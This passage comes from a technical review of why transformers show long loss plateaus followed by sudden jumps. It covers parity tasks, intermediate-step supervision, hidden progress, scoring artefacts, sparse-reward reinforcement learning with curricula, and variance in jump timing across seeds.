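The number of possible patterns may explain why the middle is hardest. There are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16, 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight. Parities of more bits are also harder to learn because selecting only some of the right bits doesn't help. The easy cases at the dense end don't help distinguish between these explanations, because the network can use a shortcut. If every output is the parity of all the bits, the outputs are identical, and the network can repeat the previous one. If each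 output leaves out one bit, the network can calculate it from the previous output and two input bits.

With eight relevant bits out of 16, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the attention bias, but converged in under 1,000 with it. Learning to calculate the parity of eight bits is therefore fairly quick once attention selects them.

More heads may help because each one is another chance to find the right pattern. A network with 128 heads of a single entry each still learned the bit task quickly, though such small heads were a disadvantage on the grid. More layers made the bit task harder. Networks with one layer learned it reliably, but those with 8 or 12 layers failed.

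The researchers also trained several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and a linear recurrent network, which pass information along the sequence without softmax. With 32 input bits, every architecture except MLP-Mixer stayed on the initial plateau, so removing softmax is not enough to make this task easy. But the recurrent designs compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, which could be a separate reason they failed.

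### Showing the network the intermediate steps

If the hidden steps cause the wait, revealing them should shorten it. Kim and Suzuki (2024) tested this in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, using the parity of 32 unknown bits out of 64. They broke the calculation into a tree of 31 steps, each taking the parity of two values. The first 16 steps combine the 32 bits in pairs, the next 8 combine those results in pairs, and so on up to the answer.

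Without the intermediate values, the task is an extreme case in which hidden structure can keep any network stuck, with or without softmax. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose 32 bits out of 64. For any network with gradients of limited size, the variance of the gradient across these choices is at most the square of that limit divided by the number of choices. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about which bits matter, and small errors are enough to obscure it. The formal result allows for worst-case errors in the gradient.

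Kim and Suzuki compared four ways of training a one-layer softmax transformer:

| Training signal | Result over 350 epochs |
|---|---|
| Only the final answer | Loss stuck at 0.5 almost from the start |
| Labels for every step, with the network's own earlier results as input | Loss on the steps falls, but the answer never improves and training becomes unstable |
| Labels for every step, with the correct earlier results as input | Short flat phase, then a steady fall; the network solves the task |
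| As in the second row, plus a check that blocks later steps until earlier ones work | Several short flat phases, each followed by a sharp drop; the network solves the task |

The third row uses teacher forcing, which turns the problem into 31 separate cases of sparse XOR that the network can learn in parallel. As in Han and Ghoshdastidar's analysis, the gradient for the right positions is of order $1/d^2$, and one step at a learning rate slightly above $d^2$ is provably enough. The experiment's learning rate is small, so the network still needs time to find each pair, which would explain the remaining flat phase.

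The plateau therefore gets much shorter but doesn't vanish. The loss on the final answer still drops late and suddenly, because the model can predict the last step only when all the earlier ones are right. The experiment doesn't test whether attention learns only after the output weights do, because it trained only the attention scores and kept the later calculation fixed.

The second and third rows differ in whether the network can use correct intermediate results as inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference on a harder problem. The input is a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60 rearrangements, and the answer is the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole list. Transformers that wrote down the combined result after every item reached perfect accuracy at all lengths up to 128. Others received a label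 for the result at every position but had to answer in one pass, without writing anything down. Their accuracy collapsed on lists of 16 with two layers and on lists of 64 with four layers, but was still 89% on lists of 64 with eight layers.

This failure differs from a usual plateau because a single pass through a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of dependent steps, so beyond some length no training can help. But He and colleagues also trained four-layer networks to write down only every $k$th result, and these stayed at chance. For small $k$, the cause can hardly be a limit on what the network can calculate, because a four-layer network trained with labels at every position could follow about 30 items in one pass. The networks seem instead to have failed to learn steps that the training signal leaves out. He and colleagues report final accuracies, so more training might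 still have helped.

Two theoretical results also favour written intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer softmax transformer this kind of task if the training data contain the steps. At each step, the network has to attend to the latest result and the next instruction, which it finds by matching variable names. Training on written steps can therefore teach attention based on content too. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better bound on the error for parity with intermediate steps than without them. Neither result measures how long a plateau lasts.

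### An experiment to separate the accounts

Enough hidden steps can cause a plateau by themselves, so softmax is not necessary for one. It is harder to say how much softmax and untrained output weights each contribute on an ordinary task. The effect of input length is consistent with softmax playing a role, because longer inputs give each token a smaller initial share of attention, which makes the softmax slope smaller.

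Zucchet and colleagues' toy model gives a rough idea of how the two causes could combine. We can replace its softmax with weights that train directly, and we can start the output weight $w$ at its target instead of zero. For 512 tokens of 64 entries, with each token starting at 1/512 of the attention, the loss halves after about this many time units:

| | Output weight starts at zero | Output weight starts at its target |
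|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 5,000 | 500 |
| Linear attention | 60 | under 1 |

With softmax and a trained output weight, the score advantage grows at a rate roughly equal to the relevant token's attention weight $\alpha$. This gives $\alpha \approx 1/(T-t)$, which becomes large only as $t$ approaches the sequence length $T$. With linear attention and an untrained output weight, $\dot\alpha \approx w/\sqrt d$ and $\dot w \approx \alpha/\sqrt d$ at the start, so both quantities grow exponentially, and doubling the sequence length adds only about 6 time units to the wait. In this model, nearly all of the effect of input length comes from softmax.

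The comparison depends on how linear attention is scaled, though. If each score is divided by the sequence length, as in Lavie and colleagues' theory, linear attention takes about 19,000 time units, several times longer than softmax. The gradients on its scores also shrink with length, and it lacks the exponential that speeds softmax up near the end. Differences in scaling might partly explain why softmax was slower in one study and faster in another.

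The moving-window sum would be a good test of this in a real transformer, because linear attention can solve it and its input length is easy to change. Gopalani and Hu's experiments don't include a run in which everything except $W_Q$ and $W_K$ comes from a trained network. Researchers could do that run with both softmax and linear attention, using many seeds and tuning the learning rate separately for each. If the wait disappeared with linear attention and grew with input length under softmax, that would support Hoffmann and colleagues' account. If it disappeared with both, the output weights would be the main cause.

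If a wait remained with linear attention, that would suggest a cause the toy model leaves out, such as the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Each matrix gets little gradient while the other is small. Earlier work cited by Goel and colleagues found that linear attention can learn very differently when a single matrix replaces the two. Repeating the experiment with a merged matrix would show whether the product accounts for the remaining wait.

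## Whether the network learns while the loss is flat

A network's parameters can change while its loss stays flat. In Zucchet and colleagues' toy model, the output weight reaches a quarter of its target before the loss has fallen by more than about 1%. But that model has only two parameters, and those of a full network might change at random during the plateau until they reach a solution. The sudden improvement might also be only an effect of how researchers score the network.

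### Random search or gradual progress

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks learn parities by random search. In a parity task, the answer is the product of $k$ particular inputs out of $n$, each 1 or −1. The product of any other $k$ inputs has zero correlation with the answer, even if only one of them is wrong, so it seems that a network could only try one set after another.

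Many kinds of network, including small transformers, were trained on tasks with up to 30 inputs, of which up to 4 were relevant. Nearly all showed a long plateau and then a fast drop in loss, but the timing doesn't fit random search. A random search sometimes succeeds early, and its most likely finishing time is the first step. None of a million training runs finished far ahead of the typical time. Runs with the same initial parameters but different data finished at similar times. Very wide networks were also no faster than moderately wide ones, although extra width should help if each unit is a separate search.

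While the loss is flat, the network follows a weak signal in the gradient. Barak and colleagues derive a formula for the expected gradient of a single unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative, with all weights starting at 1. For 31 inputs of which 2 matter, the formula gives −0.072 for each relevant weight and +0.0025 for each of the others, so the gradient distinguishes the relevant inputs from the others, as it did in Han and Ghoshdastidar's sparse XOR task. With 4 relevant inputs, the relevant weights still have the largest gradients, but these are 29 times smaller than with 2. Random variation between batches can easily hide such a small signal. The proof for a full network therefore needs enormous batches, although in the experiments many networks learned even with one example per step.

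A second, simplified network shows why this progress doesn't appear in the error. The inputs come in $k$ groups with one relevant input each, and the network multiplies the weighted sums of the groups. Each relevant weight then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With four groups of 100 inputs and all weights starting at 1, the relevant weights follow

$$w(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2t}}$$

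The other 99 inputs in each group act as noise. By our calculation, the error falls below 49% only when $w$ passes 5, at time 0.48, and reaches zero when $w$ passes 99, at time 0.49995. The network spends 96% of its training time with an error above 49%, close to chance, even though the relevant weights grow fivefold in that period. Barak and colleagues proved that for three or more groups, the share of training time spent near chance approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

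They also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose steadily during the plateau and behaved differently when the network trained on pure noise. So on parities, the network makes progress while the loss is flat, although a weight can change a lot without the network computing anything recognisable.

### Intermediate results that appear early

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for recognisable computations in transformers trained on ten standard algorithmic tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, breadth-first search through a graph, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. They carried out 18,544 training runs, none of which repeated an example. On six of the tasks, the best achievable loss barely improved over a wide range of computing budgets and then dropped rapidly.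 The loss also dropped suddenly within individual runs.

For each task, Naidu and colleagues took an intermediate result from the textbook algorithm, such as the carry bit in addition, and trained linear probes to read it from the network's internal vectors. They used the same probes on a network with random weights as a baseline. The probes could detect the carry for the early digits before the loss on addition began to fall. Naidu and colleagues found similar early features in multiplication, the search task and the largest-sum task, and they call all of these quiet features.

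As with the parities above, a network can learn most parts of binary addition, including the carry, without lowering the loss. Each bit of the sum is the parity of the two input bits at that position and the carry. The input bits are random, so a network that computes only the carry still has a 50% chance of getting the next bit right. The last bit of the answer is an exception, because it is itself a carry.

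However, at larger computing budgets, many quiet features became harder for the probes to read again after the loss dropped. Naidu and colleagues described these features as disappearing in the 2025 version of their paper. The 2026 version adds that the probes still did better than the random baseline, so some of the information remained. The network may have started representing it differently, but nobody has tested this.

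The order of learning also doesn't follow the algorithm. Some features seemed to appear at the same time as the features the algorithm computes from them. Breadth-first search keeps a queue of vertices to visit and updates it after each step, but the network learned the queue for late steps before the queue for early ones. This may be because the queue is usually short near the end of the search and so easy to predict. A network that has learned part of the textbook computation is therefore not necessarily partway through learning the textbook algorithm.

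### Information a probe can read and information the network uses

Because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, the usual check is to remove the information and see whether performance suffers.

Naidu and colleagues did this with the probes themselves. A probe computes $w \cdot x + b$ from a vector $x$ and reads a positive result as one value of the bit and a negative result as the other. They replaced $x$ by

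$$x^* = x - \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

which is the smallest change that leaves the probe undecided. The table shows how much accuracy on addition fell, in percentage points, compared with removing a random direction. The second feature is the next bit of the first number, which the network needs for the next digit of the answer.

| Length of the numbers | Carry removed | Next bit of the first number removed |
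|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| 32 bits | −50.4 | −92.7 |
| 64 bits | −75.1 | −6.4 |

The results for the carry consistently show that the network uses it, but the results for the input bit are erratic. At 16 bits, removing the input bit had no effect, so the network either did not use what the probe was reading or had the same information elsewhere. At 32 bits, according to the 2025 version, removing it raised the loss to 0.79 nats per token, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing every bit at random. Lost information alone can't explain this. The change must have made the network confidently wrong, perhaps because later layers received vectors unlike any they had seen in training.

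On 16-bit addition, the loss was already below one billionth of a nat before the carry was removed, so the network had solved the task. The experiment therefore shows that a trained network needs the carry, but not that the carry on the plateau helped cause the drop in loss. The result for the trained network may not apply to the plateau if the network changes its representation in between.

A better test would remove the carry during the plateau, continue training and measure whether the loss takes longer to drop. Gopalani and Hu ran a similar test on the attention map, which also improves before the loss does. They weakened the map's correct entries, and the plateau lasted longer. The evidence that hidden progress ends the plateau is therefore stronger for attention than for intermediate results such as the carry.

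### A proof that features can come first

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026) proves that the right features can form before the loss falls in one kind of network. The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer, and the weights from that layer to the output stay fixed at a small size $\alpha$. The input is a vector of $p$ random numbers, and the right answer depends only on the vector's components along $r$ directions.

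Kumar measured how strongly the output responds to a small change of the input in each direction. At the start, it responds equally to all directions. If $p$ is at least $64r$ and exceeds $r$ by at least 400, and $\alpha$ is small enough, there is a later time at which the $r$ directions with the strongest response are exactly the right ones. The loss is then still within 1% of its initial value. A substantial fall comes only after a time of about

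$$\frac{0.05\,\sigma_Y}{\alpha\bar\eta}$$

where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the answers and $\bar\eta$ the learning rate.

Halving $\alpha$ doubles this wait but doesn't change when the features become right. This is because the training method, an idealised version of the Muon optimiser, rescales the gradient so that the hidden weights take steps of a fixed size, however small the gradient is. With plain gradient steps, a small $\alpha$ would slow the features down as well. The theorem therefore shows that a network can learn the right features on a plateau, but not that transformers usually do so on two-step tasks.

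Kumar also trained deep networks without attention. When Kumar froze every layer after the first, the loss changed by at most 5% in almost all runs, while the first layer kept moving towards the right directions. Unfreezing the later layers partway through brought the loss down. As in Zucchet and colleagues' model, useful features had little effect on the loss until the layers that used them could adapt.

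### Whether the score creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden jumps between model sizes come from the choice of score. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if every token is right. If each token is independently right with probability $p$, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$.

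| Accuracy per token | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, but the first two improvements add less than 3 percentage points to the score and the last two add 89. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model in the first row will usually score zero on 100 questions, as if it had no ability.

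Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as model size increased, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scores, one that requires an exact match and one that counts only the top-ranked option in a multiple-choice question. They also produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable score.

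This argument is strong, and it also applies to training curves. A plot of exact-match accuracy on long answers will show a late, steep rise even if the network improves steadily. But the argument depends on the loss per token falling smoothly, and in abrupt learning that loss plateaus and then drops. In Hoffmann and colleagues' four-number task, the answer is a single token, so there are no token probabilities to multiply. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct answer. This function has no threshold, so the loss can drop suddenly only if $p$ rises suddenly.

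In language models, some jumps also remain when accuracy is replaced with a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored training checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which is based on squared errors in the probabilities. On both measures, as with accuracy, performance rose above chance only once the model's general loss had fallen below a certain level. The Brier score improved before that point but was still no better than random guessing. A model can make this early improvement just by becoming less confident in wrong answers, so it doesn't always show that the model is learning the skill.

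The smoother scores may measure something other than the ability in question. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling task, the number of token errors was only weakly related to exact-match accuracy and barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

Sharp drops in the loss also coincide with the learning of particular skills. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes transformers trained on algebra problems whose symbols change meaning between sequences. The models first learned where the punctuation goes and then which symbols could be answers. At the next sharp drop in loss, they learned to copy facts stated earlier in the sequence, first word for word and then with the two terms swapped. The stages occurred in the same order across seeds and settings, which would be hard to explain if the drops were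 an effect of measurement.

### A smooth loss made of many jumps

Conversely, a smooth loss does not imply that a network learns everything gradually. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show why with a task made up of 500 parity problems. Each problem uses its own set of 3 bits from 100 shared input bits, and extra bits indicate which problem to solve. The $i$th problem appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-1.4}$.

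The loss on each of the 500 problems stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, but the average loss fell smoothly. The drop on any one problem is too small to see in the average unless that problem is common. The 100th most common problem makes up about 0.05% of the data, so going from guessing to a perfect score on it lowers the average loss by only 0.0004 nats.

The average loss can follow a smooth power law even if the network learns each problem suddenly. Suppose the $k$th most common problem has a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, and the time needed to learn a problem is inversely proportional to its frequency. The 100th problem then takes $100^{1.4}$, or about 630, times as long to learn as the first. After $S$ steps, the network has learned roughly the first $S^{1/1.4}$ problems. The problems it hasn't learned contribute a loss proportional to $S^{-0.4/1.4}$,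 or about $S^{-0.29}$.

Michaud and colleagues proposed that language models learn in the same way, by acquiring many small skills that a model either has or lacks. Their evidence from the Pythia models is mixed. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, as the proposal predicts for a token that needs a single skill. For most tokens, the loss dropped at several sizes, which could mean either that most tokens depend on several skills or that many skills improve gradually.

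Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method, POLCA, for separating skills that affect the same token. It splits the loss in two ways, by example and by direction in the space of parameters. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$, the change in loss from one checkpoint to the next is roughly

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\rangle$$

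plus a correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the example's loss in that direction, and the second is how far the parameters moved in it. The method uses directions in which the loss curves most strongly at some point in training and discards those that don't lower the loss overall. It then adds up the changes over time and groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

One test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but didn't isolate carrying. In the best of these groups, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group found by POLCA. More than a third of the POLCA groups, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves, showed a sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

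The 97% figure makes POLCA look somewhat better than it is, because it describes the purest of many groups. POLCA forms groups separately for each direction, which gives it more chances to find a pure one. A sudden fall in loss along one direction can also coincide with a rise along another, so it doesn't always mean that the network's predictions improved. Still, POLCA recovered carrying without anyone specifying it beforehand, whereas Naidu and colleagues had to choose the feature in advance.

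Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a language model with 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups changed suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. The researchers chose the final labels by hand, and they haven't tried the method on large models, where computing the directions and saving enough checkpoints would take a lot of computation and storage.

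## Plateaus in reinforcement learning on multi-step problems

The plateaus described so far come from supervised training, in which every example includes the right answer. Language models now also learn many multi-step problems by reinforcement learning. The model writes an attempt at a problem, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the choices in rewarded attempts more likely. A model that never reaches a right answer never gets a reward of 1, so training can stall even if its attention works well.

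### Why rare success means little gradient

A common method called GRPO has the model make a group of $K$ attempts at each problem. In a simple variant called Dr. GRPO, an attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j r_j$$

(Standard GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) The gradient raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is ¾ and each failure gets −¼. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the gradient. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a group with no successes also adds nothing in several related methods, including the paper's own, which gives harder problems more weight.

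If a model gets each of $n$ steps right independently with probability $p$, it solves the whole problem with probability $p^n$, so success quickly becomes rare as problems get longer. Exact-match scores are low on long answers for the same reason.

| Steps | Solved if $p$ = 0.9 | Solved if $p$ = 0.5 | All 16 attempts fail if $p$ = 0.5 | Training time from $p$ = 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 60% | 51 |
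| 10 | 35% | 0.1% | 98% | 570 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.0001% | 99.998% | 237,000 |

More attempts would turn up more of the rare successes, but the average gradient would still be small. Suppose a single parameter $s$ controls every step, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The success rate then has the slope

$$\frac{d\,p^n}{ds} = n\,p^n(1-p)$$

With a label for every step, the loss would be $-n \ln p$, and its slope would have size $n(1-p)$. Rewarding only the final answer therefore multiplies the gradient by $p^n$. The last column of the table gives the time that gradient ascent needs under this rule, with the gradient divided by $n$. With labels for every step, it would be about 10 units for any number of steps. On a ten-step problem, the model spends 85% of the time with a success rate under 2%, so even one parameter is enough for a plateau. (Real attempts can be more forgiving, because a model may notice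 a mistake and correct it.)

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the size of the expected gradient for a problem is at most a constant times $\sigma^{2/3}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's possible attempts. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate $P$, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is close to zero if success is rare. Adam doesn't solve this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so the hard problems still contribute little compared with the easy ones. A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning did help. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

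### From no solutions to nearly all of them

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a long plateau and then a sudden jump in the performance of language models. In their main task, which comes from a puzzle game, the model writes a program in a language invented for the study. The program must accept a sequence of colours if it contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these problems even with 128 attempts at each. Training made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward.

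Sun and colleagues then began with a warm-up of about 100 steps, in which the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. This reward rose and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. Each training step contained 768 attempts, so even at 0.01% a complete solution would appear only about once in 13 steps. After the warm-up, they rewarded only complete solutions. The share of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved nearly all the test problems. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 GPUs, so the 450-step plateau lasted more than a day.

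Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, showed the same pattern on this task. Qwen3-4B also showed it when writing programs to simulate bouncing balls. It could already solve a few of those problems, so it needed no warm-up, and its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. On a third task, which involved more complex colour patterns, Qwen3-4B's success rate jumped but later collapsed. Sun and colleagues don't identify the cause, but recommend stabilising training or stopping it early. The published settings list a single seed, so 450 steps is the length of one plateau rather than an average.

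They call the jump grokking, but unlike the networks that Power and colleagues studied, the model could hardly solve any of its training problems before the jump. The jump is an example of abrupt learning that appears in the reward rather than the loss.

### Getting the first successes

Sun and colleagues tried several ways to shorten the plateau. Adding earlier successful attempts to later groups made the jump happen sooner, but the rise after it was slower than with ordinary GRPO. Showing the model the tests it had failed and letting it continue also made the jump happen sooner, but it made training less stable.

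Training on other tasks first could replace the warm-up, but only if those tasks were related to the main one. After some basic puzzles, one version of the model was trained on matching colour patterns and another on reading colours as binary numbers, which was about equally hard. Only the first version then learned the main task, which also requires finding patterns. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never produced a complete solution during training, even with the warm-up.

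Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never succeeded, and its success rate stayed at zero under four training methods, including three designed for sparse rewards. One of these three scores each step by how much it changes the success rate of further attempts from that point, so every step scores zero if all those attempts fail. Sun and colleagues' warm-up avoided this problem because a program can pass some tests even when no attempt passes them all.

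Adding easier graphs did work, with no change to the training method. When half of the problems had five branches of five nodes, the model learned the hard problems as well. Graphs with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, didn't help. On graphs with two branches, the model learned to check both and then answer, which doesn't work on graphs with ten branches. A mixture of all four kinds of graph worked, so success didn't require knowing in advance which easy problems would help.

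Papers from the second half of 2026 describe the lack of successes as a practical problem for coding agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to fix bugs in real software. After several changes to stabilise training, the average reward was still flat (0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146). Only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The run ended without a jump in reward, and its reward curve doesn't show whether one would have come later.

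*RLVP* (2026) adds rewards for actions that a program can check, such as running the tests, and penalties for destructive commands. Failed attempts then get different scores, so there is a gradient even when every attempt fails, though it may not lead to a correct fix. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the model hints after a group of failures and reduces them as the model improves. If an attempt succeeds 1% of the time without a hint and 20% of the time with one, eight attempts without hints have an 8% chance of including a success, while four without hints followed by four with hints have a 61% chance.

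### Short and long problems together

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of why easier problems help and when they don't help enough. In its model task, a transformer reads a list of $L$ instructions and applies them in order to a starting state, writing down the state after each one. At each step, a softmax attention head has to find the right instruction, and a fixed feed-forward network then applies it. Training changes only the attention, and the reward depends only on the final state.

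The feed-forward network can tolerate some attention on the wrong instructions. An instruction with attention weight $a$ gives the state it leads to a weight of $d^{\,Ca}$ in the output, where $d$ is the number of states and $C$ measures how strongly the feed-forward network responds. States that no instruction leads to get a weight of 1. For ten instructions, 60 states and $C = 5$, this gives:

| Attention on the right instruction | Chance of a right step | Chance of ten right steps |
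|---|---|---|
| 10% (even attention) | 6% | under one in a trillion |
| 20% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 40% | 98% | 79% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 97% |

A steady improvement in attention thus produces a sudden rise in success. The model also reaches the right final state by chance in about one in 60 attempts, but the rewards for these attempts are almost useless for learning because most of the steps in them are wrong.

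With problems of a single length, Huang and colleagues proved that training succeeds if there are at most $C$ steps. Beyond $2C$ steps, the initial gradient shrinks exponentially with length. With a mixture of lengths, the short problems can get the long ones started, because both use the same attention matrix. The gradient from problems of length $L$ is roughly proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

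where $\Delta$ is close to the chance of getting one step right. This has the same form as the one-parameter slope above. The factor $\Delta^L$ is tiny for long problems that the model can't yet solve, and $1-\Delta$ is tiny for short problems that it has nearly mastered. A plateau occurs if the gradient from the short problems fades before the long ones produce a useful gradient of their own.

Suppose that the short problems have five steps and that the long ones become solvable once the right instruction gets 40% of the attention. If the long problems have 15 steps, the attention scores that reach this threshold give the right instruction 70% of the attention on the short problems, and the model gets about 4 in 100,000 of their steps wrong. If the long problems have 35 steps, the figures are 85% and 2 in a million. The factor $1-\Delta$ on the short problems is about 25 times smaller in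 the 35-step case than in the 15-step case, so attention improves much more slowly as it approaches the level at which the long problems become solvable.

Let $R$ be the ratio between one length in the mixture and the next, $L_{\max}$ the greatest length and $\eta$ the learning rate. For a moderate ratio, the wait between mastering one length and first making progress on the next is at most about

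$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\; d^{\,\frac{CR}{C+R}-1}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For very large ratios, the wait is of order $(L_{\max}/\eta)\,d^{\,C-1}$. With $C = 5$, the exponent of $d$ is therefore 4 for very large ratios and at most 0.9 for a ratio of 3. Moderate ratios give a fairly steady climb from one length to the next, and large ones give a long plateau and then a fast rise.

The experiments agree with the theory on which mixtures are hard, but some runs ended before any jump in success. A small transformer trained only on problems with 15 or 45 steps made little progress. When trained on a mixture of 5-, 15- and 45-step problems, it learned each length in turn. When the mixture had only 5- and 35-step problems, its success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout training.

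Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen models to multiply two numbers of equal length. The 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained on three or four digits, but its accuracy stayed at zero for 1,000 steps when trained on five. Training on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits produced steady progress. Training on only three, six and nine digits produced a long plateau, and nine-digit accuracy never rose. Ordinary long multiplication needs four times as many digit products for six-digit numbers as for three-digit numbers, so the gap in difficulty may be larger than the twofold difference in length. Hard problems can also require new skills as well as more steps, and the theory doesn't cover new skills.

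### Is this the same problem as small attention gradients?

Rewards given only at the end of an attempt can cause a plateau without softmax attention, or without any attention at all. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a transformer with linear attention. The model is given the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and must find the end of the chain containing that point by writing one point at a time. An attempt stops when the model reaches the end of either chain, so moving at random earns a reward about half the time. If the training data contain too few starting points near an end, the model's behaviour provably stays almost unchanged even after training for a time exponential in the chains' length. Although rewards are frequent, they depend too little on any single step to guide learning.

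In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solved a model with no attention, in which an agent makes a series of movements and is rewarded mainly for ending near a target. The learning time grows exponentially with the squared distance between the agent's initial endpoint and the target. Doubling that squared distance from 10 to 20, in units of the effective target size, makes learning take roughly 60 times as long. The number of movements has no such effect. This doesn't contradict the $p^n$ rule, because the movements add up and one can make up for another, so extra movements don't make success rarer.

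In Huang and colleagues' model, both the softmax and the reward shrink the gradient, and we can compare their effects. With even attention over ten instructions, the softmax slope $a(1-a)$ is 0.09, about a third of its maximum. The chance of getting all ten steps right is under one in a trillion, so nearly all of the missing gradient is due to the reward. Huang and colleagues also proved that the same network, with the same softmax, learns much longer problems if it gets a label for every step.

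The two causes can still make each other worse. When the model pays little attention to the right instruction, it completes each step less reliably and earns fewer rewards, and without rewards its attention doesn't improve. Sharper attention might therefore shorten this kind of plateau too. But the direct evidence for a link comes from this simplified transformer. Sun and colleagues tracked rewards and success rates in their language models, not the gradients reaching attention. Measuring those gradients during the 450 flat steps and repeating the run with a lower attention temperature would test whether the link matters in practice.

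## How far the timing depends on chance

Sun and colleagues' 450-step plateau might have been half as long or three times as long with another seed. If runs with identical settings jump at different times, the best possible forecast from the settings alone is a range of training steps. How useful that range is depends on how much the timing varies between seeds.

### A high cluster and a low cluster

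Most graphs of ability against model size show one run per size, but for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with hundreds of random seeds at each size. In their main task, the network adds two numbers and writes the answer last digit first, with markers showing which digits belong together. The numbers have up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test.

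With 200 random seeds per network size, the test scores at many sizes fell into a high cluster and a low cluster. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. The share of runs above 20% accuracy rose more gradually, apart from one abrupt increase between two and three layers.

Gradual changes in the odds of a high score can look like a sudden gain. Suppose, for example, that a run scores either 5% or 90%, and that we train ten seeds at each of three sizes.

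| Model size | Runs scoring 90% | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 of 10 | 22% | 5% |
| Medium | 4 of 10 | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 6 of 10 | 56% | 90% |

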